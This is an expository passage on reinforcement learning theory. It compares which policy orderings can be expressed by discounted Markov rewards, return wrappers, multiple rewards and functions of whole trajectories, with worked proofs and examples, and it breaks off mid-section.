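# Can reward-based and trajectory-based objectives express the same policy orderings?

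## What does it mean for an objective to express a ranking of policies?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to another state. A designer usually specifies the desired behavior with a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. The agent then looks for a policy (a way of acting) that collects the most reward on average, with later reward counting for less.

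Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one such number captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of that claim and found tasks that no reward of the usual kind can capture. A designer could instead use separate rewards, say one for speed and one for safety, and combine their totals by some rule at the end. Or she could score each complete history of behaviour instead of each step. Each of these methods ranks policies from better to worse, so we can ask whether they produce the same rankings.

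Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of these notations, or formalisms. Among those that use rewards or functions of whole histories, the ordinary discounted reward is strictly less expressive than the others. But a single reward becomes exactly as expressive as several rewards, and as an arbitrary function of the whole history, if the designer may apply any function to the reward total before averaging. This equality depends on having no limits on which functions she may use.

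### Environments, policies and trajectories

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a probability distribution over starting states. It does not include an objective. Textbooks usually combine the environment and the objective in a "Markov decision process", but Subramani and colleagues define them separately so that they can vary the objective while holding the environment fixed.

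A transition is one step in an environment, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. X is the set of all transitions, and |X| is the number of them. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transitions. A trajectory ξ is an infinite sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) that records one complete run.

A stationary policy gives the probability of each action from the current state alone, regardless of the time step or what happened earlier. Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies because common algorithms, such as Q-learning, produce them. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over trajectories.

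The smallest interesting environment has one state and two actions, a and b, which both lead back to that state. A stationary policy here is a single number p, the probability of playing b, so the space of stationary policies is the interval from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the agent always plays a, at p = 1 it always plays b, and in between it chooses at random at every step.

Now take the task "the first two actions differ". The agent succeeds if it plays a then b, which has probability (1−p)p, or b then a, which has probability p(1−p). Its chance of success is therefore 2p(1−p). This peaks at p = 1/2, where the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0 at both ends. The policies p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 both score 0.42 and so tie, as p and 1−p always do. One can rewrite the score as 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², which shows that the task simply ranks policies by how close they are to a fair coin. (An agent with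 memory could play a, then b, and succeed every time. A stationary policy cannot, because it meets the same state twice and has no way to tell the two occasions apart.)

### Returns and occupancy measures

A reward function R assigns a real number to each transition. It is "Markov" in that the number depends on the current transition and on nothing earlier. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and strictly less than 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

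G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The return G has infinitely many terms, but its value is always finite. There are finitely many transitions, so some number M bounds the absolute value of every reward, and G lies between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ). The expected return E[G] is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy generates.

There is another route to the same average, and it makes the limits of ordinary rewards much easier to see. For each transition x, add up over all time steps the probability that the policy makes that transition at that step, and discount as before:

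m(x) = Σ γᵗ P(the transition at step t is x).

The resulting list of |X| numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Each number is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. In the one-state environment with γ = 0.9, the policy p = 0.3 has an occupancy of 7 for action a and 3 for action b. For every policy at this discount, the occupancies sum to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

Swapping the order of the two sums gives E[G] = Σ m(x) R(x), where the sum runs over transitions x and m(x) is the policy's occupancy of x. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function with that discount, even if they do things in a different order.

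### From an objective to an ordering

Here, an objective is anything that ranks the stationary policies of an environment. This ranking, called a policy ordering, may contain ties, but it must be complete, meaning that it compares any two policies. It must also be transitive, meaning that if π₁ is at least as good as π₂ and π₂ is at least as good as π₃, then π₁ is at least as good as π₃. Any rule that assigns each policy a real number gives a policy ordering, because the real numbers are ordered.

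Different reward functions can express the same ranking of policies, because the ranking depends only on which policies have higher expected return. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises the expected return of every policy by 1/(1−γ) and leaves the ranking unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) draws an analogy with language. It treats the reward as syntax, a string of symbols with no meaning of its own, and defines its meaning as the preference over policies that it induces. Two reward functions therefore mean the same thing when they order policies in the same way.

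An ordering of all stochastic policies determines the relative sizes of the gaps in value between policies, as well as which policy is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this for the one-step case, where the agent sees a prompt, gives one response and stops. Suppose two reward functions order all stochastic policies identically. Then some strictly increasing function turns the values under one into the values under the other. Under both rewards, the value of a mixture of two policies is the same mixture of their values, so the function has to preserve mixtures. Only a straight-line function does that, so the two sets of values can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

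Subramani and colleagues say that formalism A expresses formalism B if, in every finite environment, A can produce every policy ordering that B can produce. Two formalisms are equally expressive if each expresses the other. To disprove that A expresses B, it is enough to find one finite environment where B can produce an ordering that A cannot. The relation is transitive, so if A expresses B and B expresses C, then A expresses C.

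The definition is generous partly because it lets the designer write a new objective for each environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction to always stay *able* to return to the starting state. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising the states from which there is no way back. No single reward can express it across all environments, because those states change with the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate count this as a failure of rewards because they think a designer should not need to know how the environment works before she can state the task. It would not count as a failure under the definition of Subramani and colleagues.

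The discount factor is free as well, because it belongs to the objective rather than the environment. Someone translating an objective from one formalism into another may therefore choose a new γ. Skalse and Abate hold γ fixed when they ask whether one reward can replace several. Both freedoms make it easier for one formalism to express another, so proofs that a formalism fails are stronger results and proofs that it succeeds are somewhat weaker ones. The relation only concerns whether the required objective exists, not whether anyone could find it in practice or train an agent on it.

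### Four formalisms

The four formalisms differ in how much freedom they leave between the trajectory and the average.

| Formalism | The designer chooses | Value of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards (MR) | a reward R and discount γ | E[G(ξ)] |
| Inner nonlinear Markov rewards (INMR) | R, γ and a function h of one number | E[h(G(ξ))] |
| Inner multi-objective RL (IMORL) | k rewards, a common γ and a function h of k numbers | E[h(G₁(ξ), …, Gₖ(ξ))] |
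| Functions from trajectories to reals (FTR) | a function f of the whole trajectory | E[f(ξ)] |

In every row, the average is over the trajectories that the policy generates, and higher values are better. The functions h and f can be any functions for which the average exists. They don't have to be continuous, increasing, or computable.

The function h is called an inner wrapper because it is applied to each trajectory's return before averaging. Skalse and Abate give an example of why this might be useful. One policy always earns a return of 5, and another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 5.5 against 5. If h is the square root, the safe policy scores higher, about 2.24 against 1.66, which is the ranking a cautious designer wants. Outer wrappers, which are applied after averaging, are a different family of objectives. Using the square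 root as an outer wrapper would still rank the risky policy first, since √5.5 exceeds √5.

IMORL applies the same idea to several returns at once. Suppose a delivery robot serves two districts, with one reward for each, and let h be the smaller of the two returns. One policy tosses a coin at the start and then serves only the chosen district, so its returns are (4, 0) or (0, 4). The smaller return is 0 either way, so the policy scores 0. A slower policy that always earns (1, 1) scores 1 and ranks higher, although each district does worse under it on average. By choosing this h, the designer penalizes neglecting a district within a single run, even if other runs neglect the other district instead.

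FTR replaces rewards with a function f that assigns a number to each complete trajectory. In the running example, f(ξ) = 1 if the first two actions differ and 0 otherwise, so its average is the success probability 2p(1−p).

Each formalism in the table expresses the one above it, and the proofs take a line apiece. Start with any MR objective (R, γ). Keep both and let h be the identity, h(x) = x. Then E[h(G)] = E[G] for every policy, so INMR expresses MR. Given an INMR objective, set k = 1 and keep the reward, the discount and the wrapper. This is already an IMORL objective, one that happens to have a single reward. Given an IMORL objective with returns G₁, …, Gₖ and wrapper h, define

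f(ξ) = h(G₁(ξ), …, Gₖ(ξ)).

A trajectory determines its transitions and therefore every return. This makes f of those returns a function of the trajectory, so FTR expresses IMORL. In all of these cases, the new objective gives each policy the same number as the old one, although the definition only requires the same ordering.

So expressive power never decreases as one goes down the table. It increases at the first step and then stays the same. To see the increase, suppose that in the one-state environment action a has reward u and action b has reward v. The expected return of policy p is then ((1−p)u + pv)/(1−γ), which is a straight line in p. No straight line has its only maximum at p = 1/2, so MR cannot rank policies by 2p(1−p), but FTR can. Subramani and colleagues prove that INMR expresses FTR by choosing a reward that gives every trajectory a different return. This closes the chain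 of inclusions into a loop, so INMR, IMORL and FTR all express one another.

### Why compare whole orderings?

Requiring an objective to match a full ordering of policies may seem too strict. A designer generally wants good behaviour, and may not care how an objective ranks the 400th-best policy against the 401st. A weaker test would ask only whether a formalism can rank the desired policy first.

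This test is too easy to pass. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just a stationary, deterministic policy (one that never randomises), some Markov reward always expresses it. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gives the maximum return of 1/(1−γ), and straying from it in any state the agent reaches gives less. Ordinary rewards look almost perfect on this test, so it would leave little to compare.

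The test also ignores how an objective ranks suboptimal policies, which matters during training. In a complicated environment, the learning algorithm usually does not find the best policy. Skalse and Abate give robotics as a case where a global optimum is typically out of reach. The algorithm chooses among suboptimal policies, and the objective has to rank them correctly to guide it toward better ones. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason for comparing objectives by the policy orderings they can express.

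Two objectives can share an optimal policy and still rank other policies very differently, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose the task is "the first two actions are the same", worth 1 for two a's and 1.1 for two b's. The value of policy p is then (1−p)² + 1.1p². Always playing b is best, at 1.1, and it is also best under an ordinary reward that gives 1 for b and 0 for a. Always playing a is worth 1 on the task, which beats every policy that plays b with a probability above 0 and below roughly 0.95, but the reward ranks it last. Moving from p = 0 to p = 0.5 therefore raises the expected return while lowering the task value from 1 to 0.525.

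Abel and colleagues raise a similar objection using a grid world, a small board with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", then walking into the fire and standing still at the start are both just non-optimal, though most people would want to tell them apart. Abel and colleagues therefore allow richer kinds of task, including a set of acceptable policies, which divides policies into good and bad, and a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared.

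Acceptable sets improve on a single optimum, but they require a further decision about what counts as success. Abel and colleagues distinguish a strict reading, on which all the acceptable policies must be exactly optimal, from a looser one, on which they need only beat every unacceptable policy. The two readings give different results in an environment with two states and two actions in each, where the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. Giving the second action a lower reward than the first in each state ranks that policy last, which satisfies the looser reading. But any reward that makes the other three policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal, so no reward satisfies the strict reading.

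Comparing whole orderings reveals any gap that comparing acceptable sets would reveal. If A can produce every ordering that B can, then A can also produce every division into acceptable and unacceptable policies that B can, because a division keeps only part of the information in an ordering. Subramani and colleagues choose orderings as the most fine-grained unit that they know of. The drawback is that a formalism can fail this test because of differences that no one would care about in practice. Such a strict test seems right for comparing what the formalisms can express, but a failure needs closer examination before anyone calls it a defect.

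Abel and colleagues also consider tasks that rank trajectories instead of policies. Ranking only trajectories would hide what inner wrappers add. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that when nothing is left to chance, the preferred trajectory is the one with the greater return. The return and its square root rank every pair of trajectories the same way, since the square root is increasing. They ranked the safe policy and the gamble differently because a policy is a lottery over trajectories, and ranking lotteries requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

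Whether ordinary rewards can express a ranking also depends on which policies it covers. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, while Subramani and colleagues include randomised ones. In the one-state example, the only deterministic policies are "always a" and "always b". Both are certain to fail the original task, so they tie, and a reward of 0 for everything reproduces the tie. Ordinary rewards fail to express the task's ranking only when randomised policies are included. With a single state, they can express any ranking of deterministic policies, because each policy is just one action and the designer can rank the actions however she likes by assigning them rewards. A ranking of deterministic policies that ordinary rewards can't express requires at least two states, so that what the agent does in one can change how the task values what it does in the other.

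## Which rankings can a plain discounted reward not express?

A Markov reward depends only on the current transition, so a designer can use it to specify how good each transition is, but not how good it is in combination with other transitions. This rules out many policy rankings, including some simple ones.

### Value is linear in the occupancy measure

The formula E[G] = Σ m(x) R(x) came from swapping the sums over time steps and transitions. This is valid because the absolute values of the terms for step t sum to at most γᵗM, where M bounds the size of the rewards, so the double sum converges to the same value in any order.

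Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose the occupancy measure of π₃ is 30% that of π₁ plus 70% that of π₂. Then the value of π₃ is 30% of the value of π₁ plus 70% of the value of π₂, whatever the rewards are. (Value is generally not linear in the action probabilities themselves, because an action also affects which states the agent visits later.)

This gives a test for whether any reward can satisfy a list of preferences. Suppose a designer wants π₁ to beat π₁′ and π₂ to beat π₂′, but the occupancy measures of π₁ and π₂ have the same average as those of π₁′ and π₂′. Then the two pairs have the same average value under any reward. Satisfying both preferences would require π₁ and π₂ to have the higher average, so no reward can do it. The same argument works for longer lists and unequal weights. The converse follows from Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities.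 If no reward satisfies a finite list of strict preferences at a fixed discount, then some weighted average of the preferred policies' occupancy measures equals the average, with the same weights, for the policies they are supposed to beat.

In the one-state environment, where value is a straight line in p, Markov rewards express exactly three orderings: more b is better, more a is better, or everything ties. Occupancy measures also show why the fair coin cannot come first. At γ = 0.9, the fair coin has an occupancy of 5 for each action, the average of (10, 0) for "always a" and (0, 10) for "always b". Its value is therefore the average of theirs, so it cannot beat both. Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes "play all three with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If randomising among several actions is optimal, so is playing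 any one of them every time.

### The "exclusive or" task

With two states, Markov rewards can fail to express a ranking even of deterministic policies. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with states 1 and 2 and actions a and b, in which both actions lead to the other state. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2. Each deterministic policy is named by its actions in states 1 and 2, so ab plays a in state 1 and b in state 2. The task is an "exclusive or": the agent should choose different actions in the two states, so ab and ba tie for first place, and aa and bb tie for last.

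On average, the agent spends half of its discounted time in each state. Writing R(2, b) for the reward for playing b in state 2, and so on, the value of ab is

(R(1, a) + R(2, b)) / (2(1−γ)),

and the other values have the same form. Now compare policies that differ only in state 2:

- For ab to beat aa, R(2, b) must be greater than R(2, a).
- For ba to beat bb, R(2, a) must be greater than R(2, b).

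No reward satisfies both inequalities, and changing γ doesn't help because neither inequality depends on it. The designer wants b in state 2 if the agent plays a in state 1, and a in state 2 if it plays b in state 1, but R(2, b) doesn't depend on the action taken in state 1. The occupancy measures of ab and ba have the same sum as those of aa and bb for each of the four possible transitions.

A function of trajectories can express this ranking by giving 1 if the first two actions differ and 0 otherwise, since the agent visits both states in its first two steps. An inner wrapper also works. Let R(1, a) and R(2, b) be 1, let R(1, b) and R(2, a) be −1, and let the wrapper h be the absolute value. Every reward is 1 under ab and −1 under ba, so the absolute return is 1/(1−γ) for both. Under aa and bb the rewards alternate in sign and mostly cancel, which leaves an absolute return of 1/(1+γ). At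 γ = 0.9, the scores are 10 for ab and ba and about 0.53 for aa and bb.

### The "never leave" task

In one example, an environment has a start state and a second state that the agent can never leave. In the start state, the agent can stay or leave. The policy π_α leaves with probability α at each step. The task is to never leave the start state, and a policy's value is its probability of success.

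After t steps, the agent is still in the start state with probability (1−α)ᵗ. If α = 0, this probability is always 1. If α > 0, it shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the agent is certain to leave eventually. The value therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as α rises above 0. The resulting ordering ranks π₀ first and all other policies equal.

Discounted value cannot jump like this. Imagine running π₀ and π_α side by side, so that they match until π_α leaves. The probability that π_α leaves within the first T steps is at most αT, and in that case the two returns differ by at most 2M/(1−γ), where M again bounds the size of the rewards. If π_α leaves later than that, the returns agree for the first T steps and differ by at most 2Mγᵀ/(1−γ). The difference between the two expected returns is therefore at most

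2M(αT + γᵀ)/(1−γ).

We can make this as small as we like by choosing a large T and then a small enough α. So the value of π_α approaches the value of π₀ as α goes to 0. Suppose that some Markov reward gives all the policies with α > 0 the same value c. The value of π₀ is the limit of these values, so it is also c. Then π₀ ties with the rest, which contradicts the task.

The obvious reward for this task gives 1 for each step in which the agent stays and 0 otherwise. The value of π_α is then (1−α)/(1−γ(1−α)). At γ = 0.99, this is 100 for α = 0, about 91 for α = 0.001, about 50 for α = 0.01 and about 8 for α = 0.1. This reward ranks the best policy first, but it ranks the others by how long they tend to stay. Many designers would prefer that ranking. The original ranking is only reasonable if leaving is equally bad whenever it happens.

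Other objectives can express the jump. Subramani and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step, which is 1 for π₀ and 0 for every other policy, because a finite stay does not affect the average over an infinite run. An inner wrapper h also works with the obvious reward if h is 1 when the return is exactly 1/(1−γ) and 0 when it is lower. Only a run that never leaves earns the full return, so E[h(G)] is the probability of never leaving.

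Continuity also rules out a much larger class of rankings. Adjusting a stationary policy's action probabilities can gradually turn it into any other stationary policy, and along the way the discounted value takes every value between those of the two policies. An ordering that comes from a Markov reward therefore has either one level, where all policies tie, or infinitely many, so it cannot sort policies into "pass" and "fail" or any other finite number of grades greater than one.

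One reply is that many of these failures disappear if the state records more of the past. For example, if the state included the previous action, an ordinary reward could favor alternating in the "exclusive or" task. However, Subramani and colleagues prove that no finite memory of this kind helps with "never leave".

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task (sets of acceptable policies, partial orderings of policies and partial orderings of trajectories). They find an instance of each kind that no Markov reward can express, and "exclusive or" provides an example for all three.

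As a set of acceptable policies, the task is {ab, ba}. As a partial ordering of policies, it places ab and ba above aa and bb. For trajectories, Abel and colleagues fix the starting state and look at the first two steps. The good trajectories are "a then b" and "b then a", and their returns add up to

R(1, a) + γR(2, b) + R(1, b) + γR(2, a).

The returns of the good trajectories, "a then b" and "b then a", sum to the same four terms as those of the bad ones, "a then a" and "b then b". The good trajectories therefore cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones. The comparison involves no randomness, so the problem comes from adding rewards along a trajectory, before any averaging over trajectories.

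Abel and colleagues also state that "exclusive or" remains inexpressible for every choice of transition probabilities and every discount. This follows from policy improvement, a basic result in reinforcement learning. If a deterministic policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good everywhere, and repeating such changes leads to an optimal deterministic policy. If ab and ba both beat aa and bb, this optimal policy must be ab or ba. Suppose it is ab. If ba is not optimal, changing one of its actions gives aa or bb, and one of these must do at least as well as ba. If ba is also optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, and all four policies tie. Either way, an unacceptable policy does at least as well as an acceptable one.

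Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which allows four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so any policy that switches between directions is optimal too.

Some rankings that a discounted reward cannot express are also impossible to express with a function of whole trajectories. In one environment, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and only one of them is acceptable for the task. Both policies generate the same trajectories, so any function of whole trajectories gives them the same value.

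For tasks that a reward can express, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that finds one. It uses linear programming, a method for making a linear quantity as large as possible subject to linear inequalities. The procedure first computes the occupancy measure of each policy that the task mentions. It then treats the rewards as unknowns and turns each preference into an inequality. If π₁ should beat π₂, then

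Σ m₁(x) R(x) ≥ Σ m₂(x) R(x) + ε,

where m₁ and m₂ are their occupancy measures. Ties become equalities. Without the margin ε, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy all the inequalities, so the procedure looks for rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, the procedure returns those rewards. Otherwise it reports that none exist.

Listing every comparison between acceptable and unacceptable policies would take too long, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 3 actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 policies for 4 states but over 3 billion for 20 states. Abel and colleagues instead compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With 4 states and 3 actions, each policy has at most 8 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because of policy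 improvement: from any unacceptable policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing one state at a time without ever making the policy worse. If the acceptable policies beat all their neighbours, then the optimal policy is acceptable, so the last unacceptable policy on this path is a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, so every acceptable policy beats the starting policy too.

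The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This guarantee is less useful for a full ordering of policies, because the designer's list of preferences may itself be exponentially long. The result also requires that rewards can be any real number. If every reward must be 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

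They then used the procedure to estimate how often no reward can express a set of acceptable policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets and ran the linear program on each. Their default environment had 4 states, 3 actions, a discount of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and the default set contained two policies. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

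In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More were expressible under the looser definition of success than under the strict one, which requires every acceptable policy to be exactly optimal. Larger sets and sets with more varied policies were harder to express. This fits the "exclusive or" example, in which making two very different policies optimal also makes the policies in between optimal. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. A random set of policies also doesn't much resemble a task that someone would want done. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks occur outside contrived examples, but not how often a designer would run into one.

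In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a reward that the procedure had built. They used their 4 × 3 grid world with the goal and the fire, and made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, because next to the fire they moved in a safe direction and waited for a slip to carry them onward. The researchers trained the agent by Q-learning for 250 episodes of 10 steps and repeated the run 50 times. With the built reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up with slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that the usual reward makes other policies optimal, which doesn't make it a worse reward. The built reward also had an advantage, because the designer had already given the procedure the acceptable policies.

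### When can one reward replace several?

The fair-coin ranking also appears when a designer combines several rewards. In the one-state environment, suppose one reward gives 1 for action a and another gives 1 for action b. Their expected returns are (1−p)/(1−γ) and p/(1−γ). If the designer ranks policies by the smaller of the two returns, the best policy has p = 1/2, and the others rank by how close their p is to 1/2. This is the same ordering as the one from "the first two actions differ", so no single reward can express it, whatever the discount.

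Skalse and Abate show that one reward can replace several exactly when the rule for combining them ranks policies as a linear weighting would. They consider k rewards R₁, …, Rₖ that share a discount, and any rule that ranks policies using only the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. (The rule combines the returns after averaging, whereas IMORL combines them before.) They prove that if some single reward R with the same discount produces the same ordering as the rule, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. Conversely, a single reward can express any linear weighting of the expected returns, because the expected return of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected returns.

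The proof again uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return under R. Let d be the difference between their occupancy measures. Then Σ d(x) R(x) = 0 whenever Σ d(x) Rᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The implication holds for every direction d in the flat space containing the occupancy measures of stationary policies, not only for differences between two actual policies. This is because the occupancy measures form a solid shape within that space, so a short move in any direction from a point in the middle of the shape reaches the occupancy measure of another policy. By a standard result in linear algebra, a linear function that is zero wherever k others are all zero must be a weighted sum of those k. Differences in value under R are then the same weighted sum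 of the differences under R₁, …, Rₖ, so the weighted reward orders the policies as R does.

Skalse and Abate's claim that one can move in every direction from *any* policy is not quite right. In the one-state environment, for example, the occupancy measures form a line segment, and "always a" is at one end of it. The theorem still holds because a single point in the middle is enough for the argument.

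The theorem is related to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all of its members are, and concluded that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi allows every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. Skalse and Abate had to extend his result because an agent has infinitely many possible trajectories and can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

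The condition rules out several natural ways to combine rewards:

| Rule for ranking policies | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Use the first reward, and break ties with the next | Only if, leaving aside rewards that make all policies tie, every reward gives the same ordering as the first or its reverse |
| Use the lowest of the expected returns | Only if the same reward gives the lowest expected return for every policy |
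| Count how many rewards reach their targets | Only if, for each target, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Maximise one reward, subject to a minimum for another | Only if the two rewards are equivalent, or all policies fall on the same side of the minimum |

The rule that counts targets also fails for the reason we saw in "never leave": it sorts policies into a finite number of grades.

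### When can a reward express caution?

In the earlier choice between a safe policy and a gamble, taking the square root of the return gave the ranking that a cautious designer wanted. Skalse and Abate prove that she can't replace this wrapper with a second reward whose return is the square root of the first one's, provided that γ is at least 0.5 and the first reward is not the same for every transition. This is because two rewards with the same discount put all sequences of transitions in the same order only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root preserves order but does not have this form, and neither do the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic functions that economists use to model risk aversion.

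The argument can be put quite simply. Let x and z be the transitions with the lowest and highest reward under R₁, and let y be any other transition. When γ ≥ 0.5, one can write every number from 0 to 1/(1−γ) as a sum of selected powers of γ, much as binary digits can spell out any number between 0 and 1. A sequence made up only of x and z can therefore have any return between the two extremes. In particular, some such sequence has the same return under R₁ as repeating y forever. These two sequences must also tie under R₂. If z has a share λ of the total discounted weight in that sequence, then

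R₁(y) = (1−λ)R₁(x) + λR₁(z) and R₂(y) = (1−λ)R₂(x) + λR₂(z).

So the reward for y lies the same fraction of the way from the lowest reward to the highest under both R₁ and R₂. This holds for every y, so R₂ is R₁ multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The returns are related in the same way.

This theorem covers all conceivable sequences of transitions, including those impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the environment branches like a tree and each run ends in its own final state, a designer can choose rewards that reproduce any transformation of the return. They object, as before, that the designer would need to know the environment, but Subramani and colleagues' definition allows for that. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a cautious wrapper can produce a *policy ordering* that Markov rewards cannot express.

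It can, and one state is enough. Let three actions pay 0, 1 and 2, let γ = 0.5, and let h(G) = G − G²/8. This wrapper keeps rising over the whole range of returns, from 0 to 4, but it flattens out towards the top, so it penalises risk. Write μ for the average reward per step and q for the average of its square. A short calculation gives

E[h(G)] = 2μ − q/6 − μ²/3.

Both μ and q are linear in the action probabilities, but μ² is not. Always taking the action with reward 1 scores 1.5, and so does taking the action with reward 2 with probability about 0.589 and the action with reward 0 otherwise. The policy halfway between these two scores about 1.503, but any Markov reward that ranks the two equally would have to rank the halfway policy equal to them. The gap is tiny here. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer could lose, at worst, by using an ordinary reward to approximate an objective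 that such a reward cannot express.

They also weren't sure whether their theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5. Some such condition is necessary, because the theorem fails when γ is small enough. Suppose γ = 0.1 and there are three transitions, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 under R₁ and 0, 1 and 2.1 under R₂. At the first step where two sequences differ, their rewards differ by at least 1. Discounted relative to that step, the differences at all later steps add up to less than 0.24. The first difference therefore decides which return is greater, so R₁ and R₂ rank every pair of sequences the same way. Yet 1 is halfway between 0 and 2 but not between 0 and 2.1, so neither return is a rescaled version of the other. The proof fails here because it requires two different sequences with the same return, and at this discount there are none.

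## How can a single number stand for a whole trajectory?

With a discount of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a return is the list of rewards written as a decimal. An agent that earns 1, then 0, then 2, then 2 has a return that begins 1.022, and its digits show the rewards in order. If every transition has a different reward, the digits also identify each transition, and therefore the whole trajectory.

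A wrapper h takes only the return as input. But if every trajectory has a different return, the designer can choose the value of h separately for each trajectory, just as she can with a function f of the whole trajectory. Subramani and colleagues use this to prove that a single reward with an inner wrapper (INMR) can express functions of whole trajectories (FTR).

### When can a wrapper reproduce a function of trajectories?

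Let f be any function of trajectories. An INMR objective gives every policy the same value as f if

h(G(ξ)) = f(ξ) for every trajectory ξ,

because the two expected values are then averages of the same numbers with the same probabilities.

For a given reward and discount, such an h exists exactly when f takes the same value on any two trajectories with the same return. Suppose two trajectories both have a return of 2, but f is 0 on one and 1 on the other. Then h(2) would have to equal both 0 and 1. If trajectories with the same return always have the same value of f, we can define h(x) as the value of f on any trajectory whose return is x.

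Some objectives pass this test with a familiar reward and discount. In the one-state environment with γ = 0.9, suppose one reward gives 1 for action a, another gives 1 for action b, and the designer sets f, the value of each trajectory, to the smaller of its two returns. The two returns add up to 10. If the return for b is x, the return for a is 10 − x, so the designer can drop the reward for a and use h(x) = min(x, 10 − x). Many trajectories share a return at this discount, but those with the same return always have the same f.

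The task "the first two actions differ" fails the test with the same reward and discount. Runs that start with two a's can have any return from 0 to 8.1, and runs that start with a and then b can have any return from 0.9 to 9. A return of 5 could come from either kind of run, but the task assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Subramani and colleagues choose a single reward and discount that work for every f, rather than a new pair for each task. Their choice makes the return injective, meaning that no two trajectories have the same return.

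### Decoding a return

Suppose that in the one-state environment γ = 1/3, action a has reward 0 and action b has reward 1. The rewards after the first step add at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 to the return. So a run that starts with a has a return between 0 and 1/2, and a run that starts with b has a return between 1 and 3/2. These ranges don't overlap, so the return determines the first action.

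Subtracting the first action's reward from the return and multiplying by 3 gives the return that the rest of the run would have had if it had started at step 0, so the same rule identifies the second action. For example, a return of 9/8 is above 1, so the first action is b. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3 gives 3/8, which is below 1/2, so the second action is a. Subtracting 0 and multiplying by 3 gives 9/8 again, so the agent alternates between b and a forever.

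The first two actions divide the possible returns into four intervals. The lowest return in each comes from playing a forever afterwards, and the highest from playing b forever.

| First two actions | Range of returns | Value on the task "the first two actions differ" |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 to 1/6 | 0 |
| a, b | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 |
| b, a | 1 to 7/6 | 1 |
| b, b | 4/3 to 3/2 | 0 |

From the table, we can define the wrapper h(x) as 1 if x is between 1/3 and 7/6, and 0 otherwise. The value of h between 1/2 and 1 doesn't matter because no run has a return there. The expected value of h(G) for policy p is then 2p(1−p), which reproduces the fair-coin ranking.

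To change the task, the designer only has to change the wrapper h. For the version that gives 1 for starting with two a's and 1.1 for starting with two b's, h is 1 for values up to 1/6, 1.1 for values from 4/3 upwards, and 0 in between. If a task also depends on the third action, each interval splits into two shorter ones with a gap between them. The first n actions correspond to 2ⁿ separate intervals, so the designer can make h depend on as many initial actions as she likes.

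### Why later rewards cannot cancel the first difference

The same method works in any finite environment. Subramani and colleagues start by giving each of the |X| transitions a different reward. Let m be the smallest gap between any two of these rewards and M the largest. (M is now a gap between rewards, not a bound on their size.)

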